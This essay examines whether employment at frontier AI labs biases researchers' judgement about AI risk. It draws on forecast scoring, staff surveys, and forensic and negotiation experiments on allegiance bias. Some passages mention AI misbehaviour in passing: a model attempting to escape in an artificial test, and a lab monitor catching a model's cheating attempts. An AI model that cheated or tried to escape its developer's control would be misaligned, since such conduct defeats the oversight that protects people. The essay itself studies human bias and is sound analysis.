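People who criticise the labs from outside also have audiences to please. Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, a non-profit that develops safeguards for AI companies to use. In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* (Shlegeris, 2025), he divides people who fear an AI catastrophe into radicals, who want heavy restrictions on AI development, and moderates like himself, who look for precautions that take little money or effort and try to get companies to adopt them. He accepts the common complaint that moderates become too friendly to the companies, but he thinks their work also protects their judgement in a way that campaigning doesn't.

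Shlegeris spends much of his time trying to persuade lab staff, who understand AI and know what is going on at their companies. If he bluffs, they notice and think less of him. If one step of an argument is weak, they challenge it, and he has to find better evidence or drop it. He expects to change his mind in these conversations. He can also ask for something specific and see whether anyone does it, which makes it harder to fool him by merely agreeing with him.

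A campaigner talks mostly to politicians and the public, who know much less about AI and won't pay attention for long. Suppose she says that a new model tried to escape from its developer's servers, when researchers had built an artificial test and told the model to pursue a goal at all costs. Few people in her audience would know the difference, and the careful version would get fewer readers. She may also need allies who want restrictions for unrelated reasons, and correcting them would be awkward. Shlegeris thinks these pressures have a large effect, and that many radicals end up repeating slogans. His only evidence is his impression of people he has met, and a volunteer at PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, replied that his impression didn't match their experience.

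None of this shows that people who work at labs keep independent judgement. Shlegeris, who works outside the companies, writes that working inside them "carries substantial risks for your epistemics", meaning for how well someone forms beliefs. A lab researcher has well-informed critics among her colleagues, but they share her employer. Someone at Redwood can get much of the same scrutiny without holding equity in a lab. So if Shlegeris is right, researchers may best keep their judgement by working outside a lab and arguing regularly with people inside it.

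### What a well-informed audience misses

Knowledgeable listeners have blind spots too. As one commenter under Shlegeris's post pointed out, lab staff check an argument against reality as they see it. If Shlegeris got a fact about training wrong, they would soon tell him. But if he assumed that the company will build its next model whatever happens, they might not object, because they probably assume it too. Over time he could come to accept the same limits and worry about the same problems as they do.

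Another commenter thought friendship would do more damage, because the better you know people, the harder it is to believe that their work does harm. They compared this to US Supreme Court justices appointed by Republicans, who tend to move left as they age, perhaps because their friends in Washington are on the left. Someone answered that moderates mostly deal with safety researchers, who generally aren't doing anything bad. That reduces the concern a little, but a safety researcher can unintentionally pass on her company's view of itself to her friends.

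A third objection was that the benefits Shlegeris lists would be even greater for a physicist, so moderates may reason more carefully only because they have picked easier problems. It is easier to be rigorous about a cheap way to monitor a chatbot than about how to get several governments to stop a race. But moderates and radicals both have to judge how fast AI will improve and why it might be dangerous, and a better audience could improve anyone's thinking about those questions.

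Shlegeris also agrees that protecting his relationships with companies limits what he says in public. He says the harsher things privately, sometimes to quite large groups. This may keep his own thinking honest, but he accepts that it is worse for the wider community. People who never hear a claim can't learn from it or correct it.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, thinks moderates are selected for believing things that sound reasonable. He thinks that anyone who follows the evidence to an uncomfortable conclusion stops fitting in and is called an extremist by the others, and that those who remain agree largely because agreeing is pleasant.

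Yudkowsky gave two examples from Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker where Carlsmith used to work. One was Bio Anchors, a report that used comparisons with biology to estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need, and gave a median arrival date of about 2050. The other was an old estimate by Carlsmith of a 5% risk of AI catastrophe. Yudkowsky found this absurd partly because, he said, it gave only an 80% chance that anyone would try to build agentic AI, which makes and carries out its own plans.

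Other commenters corrected Yudkowsky. Bio Anchors came out in 2020, not 2021, and Carlsmith's 80% was the chance of strong incentives to build a much more specific kind of system. According to the definition a commenter quoted from Carlsmith's report, the system would have to outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking or military strategy, plan in pursuit of objectives, and understand fairly accurately what it could do with power over people. Yudkowsky accepted the corrections.

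The commenter who explained the 80% still thought Carlsmith's report was wrong in an important way, because it multiplied the probabilities of several steps. Six steps that are each 60% likely multiply to just under 5%, although none seems unlikely alone. The result is too low if a catastrophe can happen without one of the steps. Carlsmith put the risk in double digits by the time he joined Anthropic.

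Another commenter complained that Yudkowsky was mocking other people's forecasts without having made any, but he had written in 2021 that his behaviour implied a median that "seems to fall well before 2050". The two sides disagreed less than his tone suggests. Bio Anchors gave roughly a 25% chance of human-level AI by 2040. If Yudkowsky's median was 2040, he gave it 50%, twice as much. If such AI arrives by then, he would deserve credit, but his better forecast would be weak evidence that a whole circle of people was avoiding the truth.

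He has also made forecasts that were too alarming. One commenter noted that he used to expect AI to go within days, weeks or months from almost no ability at intellectual work to being able to overpower humanity. Language models have instead improved at intellectual work over years.

Shlegeris replied that his argument has little to do with 2020, because hardly anyone was pressing AI companies to make specific changes to their safety practices then. Others pointed out that someone can ask for modest things while holding extreme beliefs, as Shlegeris does when he describes the companies as "thoughtlessly lumbering towards the destruction of the world". Yudkowsky's examples don't show that lab jobs distort people either. Open Philanthropy was not a lab, so if its staff did bend toward respectable opinions, they did so as outsiders.

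Yudkowsky's defenders said that the faults in both reports were obvious. One compared the reports to a published proof that is later refuted by a counterexample, after which mathematicians go back and find the bad step, which anyone could have spotted earlier. Another commenter answered that anyone can call an error obvious once they know the answer, so readers should credit the prediction and ignore the claim that it was easy. This seems right, at least when nobody can point to a bad step, and a wish to sound respectable doesn't leave a specific faulty line for a critic to find.

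### Standing between two camps

The lab insider who listed six distortions thinks that LessWrong, a forum much concerned with AI risk, has roughly the opposite ones. The insider finds that some of its readers copy the forms of good reasoning without the substance. But of the two sides, the insider considers LessWrong much closer to sane.

A critic of this view noticed senior people at Anthropic presenting themselves as the sensible middle, and objected that it is very easy to be in the middle if you choose the extremes yourself. Suppose a researcher's colleagues put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and the forum she reads puts it at 50%. She settles on 30% and feels balanced. Then she discovers campaigners who put it at 90%. If she counts them as the far end, the middle moves to 50%, though she has learned nothing about AI.

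The insider replied that the advice to spend time in both places was never a general rule. Nobody needs to split their week between the far left and the far right, and the insider would spend almost all of it with atheists rather than divide it between atheists and believers. But without a general rule, a researcher has to decide which groups know something worth hearing, and her colleagues may already have influenced that decision. The critic suspected that a careful person with no ties to either side would find more distortion inside labs than outside, but admitted that this is hard to show.

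### How the forecasts turned out

Forecasts are the closest thing to a neutral test, because people write them down before anyone knows the answer. The same insider says that typical lab staff often underestimate both how capable AI will become and how alarmingly it will misbehave. That would be surprising if working at a lab mainly made people believe the company's marketing.

Todd (2026) makes the broadest recent comparison, scoring 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they said would happen in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

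Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI progress. Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7%. OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

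So if the insider is right, lab staff have made the same mistake about capabilities as nearly everyone else, though Todd doesn't score them separately. Company leaders are insiders, but they also have an incentive to promise a lot because they raise money from investors, and their public predictions tend to be the most striking. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions. By August it had settled five, and four had missed, including one from the head of Anthropic and one from the head of OpenAI, both of which were too early. That fits Todd's finding but can't add much to it, because there are only five predictions and they were chosen for their loudness.

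The outsiders most worried about AI made the same kind of error as the company leaders. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI systems taking over their own development and becoming superintelligent within about three years. Lifland and Kokotajlo scored their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they predicted. They raised this to about 75% in July. Todd counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts anyone made, but it underestimated how much AI companies would earn. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

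An executive selling AI and a campaigner trying to stop it both benefit if the public expects AI to become powerful soon. So when forecasts predict faster progress than occurs, we can't use that error to tell which of the two has distorted the evidence. Both also made more accurate forecasts than people with less at stake.

Larger groups also show no clear advantage for either side. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Introducing LEAP* (2025) found that industry professionals on the panel did not differ systematically from computer scientists, economists or policy professionals. The median expert expected much less progress than the leaders of frontier labs did. But "industry professionals" is a broad category, and these findings compare people's beliefs, not their accuracy.

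The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* measures the accuracy of forecasts from an older tournament, in which 169 people made predictions in 2022 about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions with answers by mid-2025. This is some evidence that knowing a field doesn't make a person's forecasts worse, but the experts weren't chosen for working at AI companies.

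Forecasters' accuracy also depends on the question. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, almost exactly right. The same people expected AI to score 62% on Cybench, a hacking test, but it scored 82%. This was their worst miss, and it was on the most dangerous ability in the survey. Critics would have called that forecast complacent if lab staff had made it about their own model, but it came from a general group of forecasters.

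Overconfidence may be the most evenly shared fault. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini asked people for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the answer. They could choose any range from zero to 100, but on one question their ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half of them could be right. People who lean toward alarm and people who lean toward reassurance could both improve by giving wider ranges.

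AI systems might soon provide forecasts to compare with those of both insiders and outsiders. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. Their performance is less clear on unusual questions, including conditional ones such as how likely an accident would be if a company released a certain model. The specialised systems come from start-ups, but general models from the labs are only about six months behind. Claude's forecasts about Anthropic would probably not be neutral, since Anthropic makes Claude.

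### Why the better forecaster can still be biased

Even a perfect record of how accurate insiders' and outsiders' forecasts were could mislead, because insiders know things that outsiders don't. A researcher who has used a model for two months before its release can base her predictions of its test scores largely on what she has already seen.

Suppose a lab is about to publish how often its new model refuses to help with a cyberattack, and the true figure will be 80%. An employee has seen early results close to that, but she wants the launch to go well and remembers the good runs better than the bad ones, so she predicts 85%. An outsider with no stake in the answer knows only that the previous model scored 60%, and he predicts 68%. Her forecast is off by five points and his by 12, so hers is more accurate despite her bias.

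Many such forecasts would show the difference between them. If the outsider is unbiased, his errors will be large but will roughly cancel out. The insider's errors will be small and mostly in the company's favour. Private information should make her errors smaller, but it gives her no reason to err in one direction.

A better test of independence is therefore which way a researcher's errors lean when the employer has something at stake. The insider's impression was that lab staff underpredict both capabilities and alarming failures. Underpredicting capabilities doesn't obviously serve a company that sells capable models, though a weaker model is also less frightening. Underpredicting alarming failures does serve the company, because a researcher who doesn't expect trouble has less reason to delay a release. That makes the second observation more worrying, but it is still one person's impression.

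### Errors that follow the employer

Safety promises are a good subject for this test because an employee has more reason to want her own lab to look trustworthy than to want the same for its competitors. Suppose several labs each make 20 promises for the coming year, such as publishing a safety report before every release or letting an outside group test a model before it is released. Staff at one lab predict how many promises each lab will keep, and at the end of the year someone with no connection to any of the labs decides which ones were kept.

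Suppose the staff expect their own lab to keep 85% of its promises, and it keeps 65%. They expect its rivals to keep 65%, and the rivals keep 60%. They overrated their own lab by 20 points and the others by five. Ordinary optimism about promises could explain five points, but the other 15 appear only in forecasts about their employer. Ignorance can't easily explain that extra error, because the staff know their own lab best.

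Those 15 points might still not come from loyalty. Perhaps the lab had a bad year that nobody foresaw. Asking outsiders the same questions would help check this. If they overrated that lab by 12 points and its rivals by five, then seven of the 15 points reflect a surprise to everyone, and only eight are specific to the staff. Questioning staff at the rival labs would help show whether they favour their own employers by a similar amount. People also tend to be too hopeful about plans they are involved in, so university or charity staff might show some of the same eight-point gap when predicting their own projects.

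Twenty promises are too few for a reliable result, because each one changes the lab's score by five percentage points. If the lab had kept 16 of them instead of 13, its staff would have overrated it by only five points, the same as its rivals, and the effect would have vanished. Asking more employees wouldn't fix this, because they would all be predicting the same 20 promises. A convincing test would need hundreds of promises, probably over several years, and the labs would have to word them clearly enough for a stranger to judge.

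Outsiders should take the same test, since critics may be biased against the labs. If campaigners expected every lab to keep 45% of its promises and the labs kept about 60%, the campaigners would be 15 points too pessimistic. That error would favour their cause rather than any one employer. A moderate who works with one company might rate that company too highly, which would support the commenters who told Shlegeris that friendship affects judgement.

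Nobody appears to have published a comparison like this for frontier labs, although starting one would take fairly few resources. Staff could answer anonymously as long as the record showed where each worked. It would also help to question people before their first day, because those who trust a lab unusually highly are more likely to apply for a job there, so the 15 points may have been present before the lab could influence them.

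## Whether labs change people or attract those who already agree

A lab's staff can be less worried about AI than outsiders for three reasons. Less worried people may be more likely to take the jobs, the job may make people less worried, and the most worried may quit. Critics such as Elmore mostly focus on the job's influence, but all three can contribute at once.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Outsiders put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 30% on average, and people about to start work at a lab put it at 20%. Two years later, the three quarters of these recruits who are still at the lab put the risk at 12% on average, and the quarter who left put it at 28%. The average estimate among those who stayed is now 18 percentage points below the outsiders' 30%.

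Ten of those 18 points existed before the recruits started work, because they began at 20% and the outsiders were at 30%. To see how far the recruits changed, we have to average all of them, including those who left. The three quarters who stayed were at 12% and the quarter who left were at 28%, which gives an average of 16%, four points lower than at the start. The last four points come from the departures, which lowered the lab's average from 16% to 12% by removing the most worried people. Blaming the job for the whole gap would overstate its average effect more than fourfold.

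But an average change of four points can hide larger ones. Perhaps everyone was at 20% when they joined, and those who stayed became eight points less worried while those who left became eight points more worried. Or perhaps the stayers joined at 16% and the leavers at 32%, and everybody became four points less worried. Both histories produce the same averages, so we could tell them apart only if someone had asked each person how worried they were before joining.

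### Learning or distortion

The recruits' four-point fall may have been justified by what they learned at the lab, or they may have drifted toward their employer's view. One way to tell learning from drift is to ask questions on which inside knowledge helps but the employer has nothing at stake. A lab researcher should be unusually good at predicting how much time a training run saves by using twice as many chips, or which of two published methods for cleaning training data will work better on a new kind of model. Her company gains nothing from either answer, but it does have a stake in how many of its new model's cheating attempts its monitor will catch, or whether outside testers will find a serious flaw within a month of release.

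Suppose that before they join, recruits' predictions miss by an average of 12 points on both neutral and sensitive questions, which suggests that the two sets are about equally hard. After two years they miss by six on the neutral questions, so they have learned a lot. If they have learned as much about the sensitive subjects and judge them as fairly, they should miss by about six there too. If they still miss by 11, and nearly always in the company's favour, their loyalties are probably biasing their predictions enough to offset much of what they know.

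This avoids the problem that a researcher knows much less about rival labs than about her own, which weakens any comparison between her forecasts about each. But the neutral questions would be hard to write, because almost anything technical at a lab can affect a product, and people on both sides would have to agree on the questions in advance. Neither set can include the chance of a catastrophe, because nobody can score that forecast. Doing well on the sensitive questions would therefore show good judgement only on nearby subjects, though that is still better evidence than the researcher's own assurance.

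Labs sometimes rely on the opinions of staff whose inside knowledge can't be separated from the company's interest. In early 2026 Anthropic had to judge whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could automate the work of its entry-level researchers. The model had already reached the top of the scale on most of the company's autonomy tests. So the judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Anthropic concluded that the model couldn't easily do those jobs, and argued that the risk of it automating research was therefore very low.

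Those 16 people were probably among the best judges available. They also worked for the company whose safety argument would have been much harder to make if they had said yes. Their answer may well have been right, but asking them a set of neutral questions as well would have given readers something to check it against.

### What surveys of staff and experts can show

Anthropic has also surveyed its staff on a much larger scale. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of Anthropic employees and US adults in August 2026. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of adults. Over half the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, against 5% of US workers.

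The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. In both groups, people who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The researchers concluded that staff and the public probably differ in their experience of AI rather than in their theories of the labour market. Some of their results support this. Among adults who use AI at work, 26% said a task takes them a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 59% of staff.

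If that explanation is right, staff expect more because they have learned from what they have seen. But people who already expected rapid progress had more reason to apply to an AI company, and employees who stopped expecting it had more reason to leave. Sacher and colleagues surveyed staff only once, so they can't say whether all, some or none of the 91% held that belief before they were hired.

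The two samples also differed, as Park (2026) explains in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a Korean summary of the full report. Morning Consult polled 10,980 adults from an opt-in online panel and weighted their answers to match the US population. Anthropic polled its own staff and got 1,334 unweighted responses, about a quarter of its headcount when it went public. Adults could say they didn't know, and between 12% and 21% did, depending on the question. The researchers left those answers out. Staff could skip questions but couldn't say they didn't know.

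None of this comes close to explaining a gap of 52 points, and leaving out undecided adults probably made the gap smaller. A more serious limit is that lab employees also differ from the general public in education, occupation and where they live. Software engineers at a bank would have been a better comparison. The Nobel question also measures what people expect AI to be capable of, and someone who expects a great deal may be more frightened of it than the average adult.

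Surveys of AI researchers in industry and academia avoid some of these problems, because both groups know the technology. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues surveyed 1,013 US experts in 2024 for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They found the experts through the programmes of 21 AI conferences. Among those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies.

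The whole 21-point gap in confidence could come from who joins companies rather than from the effect of working there, because academics who distrust companies are unlikely to take jobs at them. Optimism also differed by gender among McClain and colleagues' experts, with 63% of men expecting AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 36% of women. If companies employ a higher proportion of men than universities do, they will tend to have more optimists on their staff even if working there changes nobody's views.

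Differences in knowledge can also produce a gap in views. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the AI experts who know least about safety research are also the least worried about a catastrophe. A company whose engineers had never encountered the arguments could therefore look complacent even if nobody there was biased. (It could also be that worried people read more about safety.) Safety researchers know the arguments well, so this explains little about their views, and surveys of "industry", which includes many companies that have never trained a frontier model, are a poor guide to them.

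The size of any gap between lab employees and outsiders also depends on which outsiders we choose. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* covers 59 people who attended a summit on existential security and answered in February 2026. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. One commenter pointed out that people who worry about AI's present harms, but doubt that human-level AI is close, would be unlikely to attend an event with that name. Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked 2,778 AI researchers a similar question in 2023, and the median answer was 5%. Lab employees who answered 12% would seem less worried than the people at the summit but more worried than those researchers.

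### New staff and veterans

Comparing new employees with long-serving ones could easily give a misleading measure of Anthropic's influence on its staff, because the company has changed whom it hires. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of its early employees came from the AI safety community. The company now has more than 5,000 staff. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that junior technical positions make up a smaller share of its hiring than before, and that hiring managers increasingly look for autonomy and judgement.

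Suppose the early recruits each put the risk at 50% when they joined and now put it at 30%, while this year's recruits start at 20%. The early recruits have become much less worried, but comparing them with the newcomers would make it seem that time at the company makes people more worried. Asking the early recruits what they used to think would help a little, but people often remember their old opinions as closer to their present ones than they were.

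### What departures add

We can see people leave more easily than we can see them change their minds. Seven people left OpenAI and founded Anthropic. Several former employees told Nolan that the seven left mainly because they felt OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough. More safety staff left OpenAI in 2024, and Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in 2026.

Many of the people who leave one lab join another. If a worried researcher moves from OpenAI to Anthropic, the average level of worry at OpenAI falls, but the average across all lab employees stays the same. So departures might explain a lot about opinion at one company but very little about the difference between insiders and outsiders. We would also need to know how many safety researchers leave for ordinary reasons, such as a shorter commute, because newspapers report resignations that come with a public warning but not these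 departures.

Some former lab employees, like Zarkesh, say they misjudged things while employed there. A critic of OpenAI describes a friend who worked there, did a lot of soul-searching, and concluded that the work was good safety research. A few months after quitting, the friend was aghast at concerns they had dismissed.

These accounts are some of the better evidence that the job itself affects judgement, because people who leave a lab lose access to its confidential information. If someone becomes much more worried after leaving, new results from inside the company are unlikely to be the reason. She may have heard better arguments from critics or had more time to think. She may also want to agree with new friends or justify her resignation. Her change of mind suggests that her surroundings affect her views, but her earlier view could still have been correct.

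The people who publish such accounts are also unlikely to be typical. If 100 people leave a lab and ten are later appalled by what they had dismissed, perhaps five of those ten will write about it. Of the other 90, perhaps one will write that their views have barely changed. Five of the six published accounts would then describe alarm, although only ten of the 100 people felt any. An account is more useful if the writer names the concern they dismissed and the answer they used to give, so that readers can judge that answer.

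### Following the same people

A better study would begin with job applicants. An independent group would ask everyone who reached a lab's final interviews how dangerous they think AI is and how far they trust the lab, and would give them both the neutral and the sensitive forecasting questions. It would question them again every six months, wherever they worked, including those who joined the lab and later left. The lab would never see individual answers, since applicants might otherwise write what they thought it wanted to read.

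People the lab nearly hired would make a good comparison group, because they wanted the job and were almost strong enough to get it. Those who declined offers were strong enough, but they may have trusted the lab less to begin with. Both groups have their own reasons to change their views. Someone who narrowly missed out may resent the lab, or stay friendly in the hope of getting in next year, and someone who declined may want to feel that she chose well. If the two groups' views changed by similar amounts anyway, these motives probably wouldn't matter much. Researchers would have to analyse separately anyone who joined a rival lab. A lab willing to go further could choose among equally good finalists by lottery, which would remove most of the doubt about whether those it hired and those it didn't were alike at the start.

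In the invented example, the recruits' figure fell from 20% to 16%, counting those who left. Suppose the figure for people who were nearly hired also started at 20% and is now 18%. Two points of the recruits' four-point drop would then reflect changes in the wider world, and the other two would come from the job. An analyst who forgot to count the leavers would compare 12% with 18% and conclude that the job's effect was six points instead of two.

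Opinion outside the labs can move fast enough to matter when judging whether labs change people's views. When Morning Consult repeated its survey in September 2026, the share of US adults who expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44% in about a month. Taking a job at a lab presumably explains almost none of that rise.

If individual estimates typically move by about 15 points over two years for all sorts of reasons, the study would need roughly 220 recruits and 220 people who narrowly missed out to have a good chance of detecting a four-point effect. Detecting a two-point effect would take nearly 900 of each. One lab probably doesn't hire enough safety researchers for that, so several labs would have to take part for several years.

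Nobody seems to have run a study like this on the staff of a frontier lab. The closest thing may be the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which collects monthly forecasts from 339 experts in industry, academia and elsewhere (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). If one in twenty moved into or out of a lab each year, the panel would yield about 17 useful cases annually, but the researchers don't appear to be tracking such moves. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares opinions over time, but only before and after a single event at Harvard University.

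Anthropic already has some experience tracking individual employees. Wilmers and colleagues followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. Because the employees were the same throughout, the rise couldn't be explained only by Anthropic hiring more productive staff. Anthropic could let outside researchers track employees' beliefs in the same way, at least from their first day.

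Anthropic may also soon have people on site who know what its staff know but don't work for the company. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it plans to bring in evaluators from several independent organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. If the evaluators' worry fell as much as the staff's, the information both groups had seen would explain the change better than salaries or shares would. Friendly colleagues could still have influenced the evaluators, who might also want Anthropic to invite them back. If the staff became much calmer and the evaluators didn't, Anthropic would find it hard to argue that its employees had simply learned more.

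## Whether money and loyalty bend experts who mean to be honest

Researchers have randomly assigned experts outside frontier labs to work for one side or the other, to see whether this changes their opinions. Nobody has run a similar experiment by randomly assigning jobs at a frontier lab.

The best of these experiments involved forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, whom prosecutors and defence lawyers hire to say how likely an offender is to commit another crime. Lawyers look for experts who they think will support them, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* explains, so real trials can't show whether being hired changes an expert's opinion.

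Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, got around this by deceiving their participants. They paid 108 experts to review offenders' files and let some believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. According to the American Academy of Forensic Sciences (AAFS, 2014), the researchers assigned the sides at random and every expert scored the same four offenders. The experts used two well-established risk tests, and those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores than those who thought they were working for the defence.

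The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average prosecution expert rated an offender as riskier than about 80% of defence experts did. Other differences were smaller, and Murrie and colleagues claim only that the effect exists among some experts.

In real cases experts also choose their side. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 forensic psychologists which side they would work for in death penalty cases. Eighteen would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and none the reverse. On average, those eighteen opposed the death penalty more strongly than the 140 who would work for anyone. So an expert may favour one side before it hires her and favour it more afterwards. Similarly, a lab can attract people who already trust it and then make them trust it more.

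### Learning your side before you read the evidence

Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, tested whether it matters when people learn which side they are on. Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, describes the design. Pairs of participants read the same 27 pages of testimony from a Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. They had half an hour to agree on a settlement. Every five minutes without a deal cost both of them money, and if they never agreed, they got whatever the real judge had awarded, minus heavy legal fees.

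Some participants learned whether they were the motorcyclist or the driver before they read the testimony. Others read it, guessed the judge's award, and learned their role just before negotiating. Pairs who knew their roles while reading failed to settle more often. When they negotiated, both groups had the same facts and the same money at stake, so the difference must have come from reading with a side in mind. The researchers had expected this because they thought people would find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change a fair estimate they had already made.

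The effect on settlements may be small. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the experiment and found that learning one's role early again made settlement less common, but by much less than in the original. Hippel and Hoeppner called the replication a success, which seems generous because their statistical comparison favoured no effect over an effect.

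There is stronger evidence that taking a side changes people's judgement of the case. *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) describes an earlier experiment in which 160 students played either a motorcyclist or a driver on opposite sides of a legal case. Those playing the motorcyclist predicted an award $14,527 higher than those playing the driver did. The actual award was $30,560. Stark and Milyavsky found a similar bias among 468 law students who acted as the two sides' lawyers.

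A researcher who writes down her conclusions about the dangers of AI before she considers joining a lab is like a negotiator who reads the file before learning her role. This supports Carlsmith's precaution of publishing his main views before he went to Anthropic. But the negotiators received no new evidence after they learned their roles, whereas a lab researcher will read new results every week as an employee. Her early conclusions protect her reading of the old arguments from bias, but they help her less each year. They may help little even at the start if she had hoped for years to work at a lab, because she then read the old arguments with a side in mind too.

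Listing the weaknesses of her own side's case might help her after she joins. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) gave the motorcycle case to 98 business students and asked about half of them to do this before guessing the award. Nine of the 26 pairs who were not asked to do the exercise failed to settle, compared with one of the 23 pairs who were. The gap between the two sides' guesses was about $22,000 without the exercise and under $5,000 with it.

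The exercise seems to work less well on people who care more about the outcome. Stark and Milyavsky found that it reduced the bias in law students' predictions but not in their views of what would be fair. They also report that other researchers couldn't reproduce the benefit with practising lawyers on real cases. Those researchers suspected that people with a lot invested in an outcome resist the exercise. A researcher who has spent two years on a safety technique is probably more like the practising lawyers than the business students.

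### Why people miss it in themselves

Steinman, Shlipak and McPhee (2001), in *Of principles and pens*, surveyed 117 doctors in training about gifts and promotions from drug companies, and 105 replied. 61% said that promotions didn't influence their own prescribing, but only 16% thought that other doctors were equally unaffected. The survey didn't measure what anyone prescribed, so some of the 61% may have been right about themselves. But if most doctors are influenced, as these respondents believed, it's unlikely that 61% of this group were unaffected.

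All 13 doctors who thought it wrong to accept lunches from drug companies had also accepted such lunches, and all 18 who thought it wrong to accept pens had accepted pens. More than two thirds of the doctors nevertheless agreed that hospitals could reasonably have rules about contact with the companies. A doctor can support a rule that covers everybody even if she thinks only her colleagues need it. The doctors all trained in one department in San Francisco, so the percentages might differ elsewhere.

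Forensic experts have the same blind spot. After their experiment, Murrie and Boccaccini sent participants their scores so they could see how they compared with others, but the experts still didn't see their own bias, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*. *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* reports that when other researchers asked forensic evaluators how to correct for bias, the evaluators suggested willpower and introspection.

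People can detect some of their own bias through introspection. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) had people act as the buyer of a company, the seller, or an adviser to one of them. After advising their clients, the advisers privately told the experimenter what they thought the company was worth. They earned a bonus if they came close to the estimate from a panel of neutral experts, which was $14 million. The sellers' advisers said $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers said $9.8 million.

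Moore and colleagues then asked the advisers how far their role had moved their private estimate. The sellers' advisers thought it had raised theirs by $0.89 million, and the buyers' advisers thought it had lowered theirs by $0.13 million. Together, these amounts account for only about an eighth of the gap. An honest lab employee who suspects she is a little biased could easily underestimate her bias in the same way and adjust far too little.

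Learning about the bias doesn't seem to help much either. When Babcock and her co-authors told negotiators about it in earlier work, neither the bias nor the number of failed settlements fell. The negotiators expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they themselves were immune. So Carlsmith's readiness to discuss the pressures on his judgement is to his credit, but it is weak evidence that he can resist them.

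### How ambiguity lets the bias in

A biased expert rarely needs to say anything false. Suppose a court wants to know how dangerous an offender is, and researchers have published how many people with his score on a risk assessment committed another crime within five years and within ten. The ten-year figure can't be lower, because it includes the first five years. A survey described in Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* found that defence evaluators were more likely to favour the five-year figure, and prosecution evaluators the ten-year one. Either choice is defensible, so an evaluator has no reason to feel dishonest.

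The same thing happened with the motorcycle case. People remembered more arguments for their own side and expected a judge to find those arguments better. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) conclude from several studies that the bias comes from evaluating information selectively. If so, people should be more biased when the evidence is more open to interpretation.

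Murrie's experiment supports this. One of his two tests follows a fairly rigid scoring scheme, and the other relies more on the expert's own reading of the offender. Who the experts believed they were working for made a bigger difference on the second test, according to Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training for Field Reliability Challenges*. More information can also increase bias. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, found that negotiators given more background information had more self-serving views of what was fair, perhaps because both sides had more facts to choose from.

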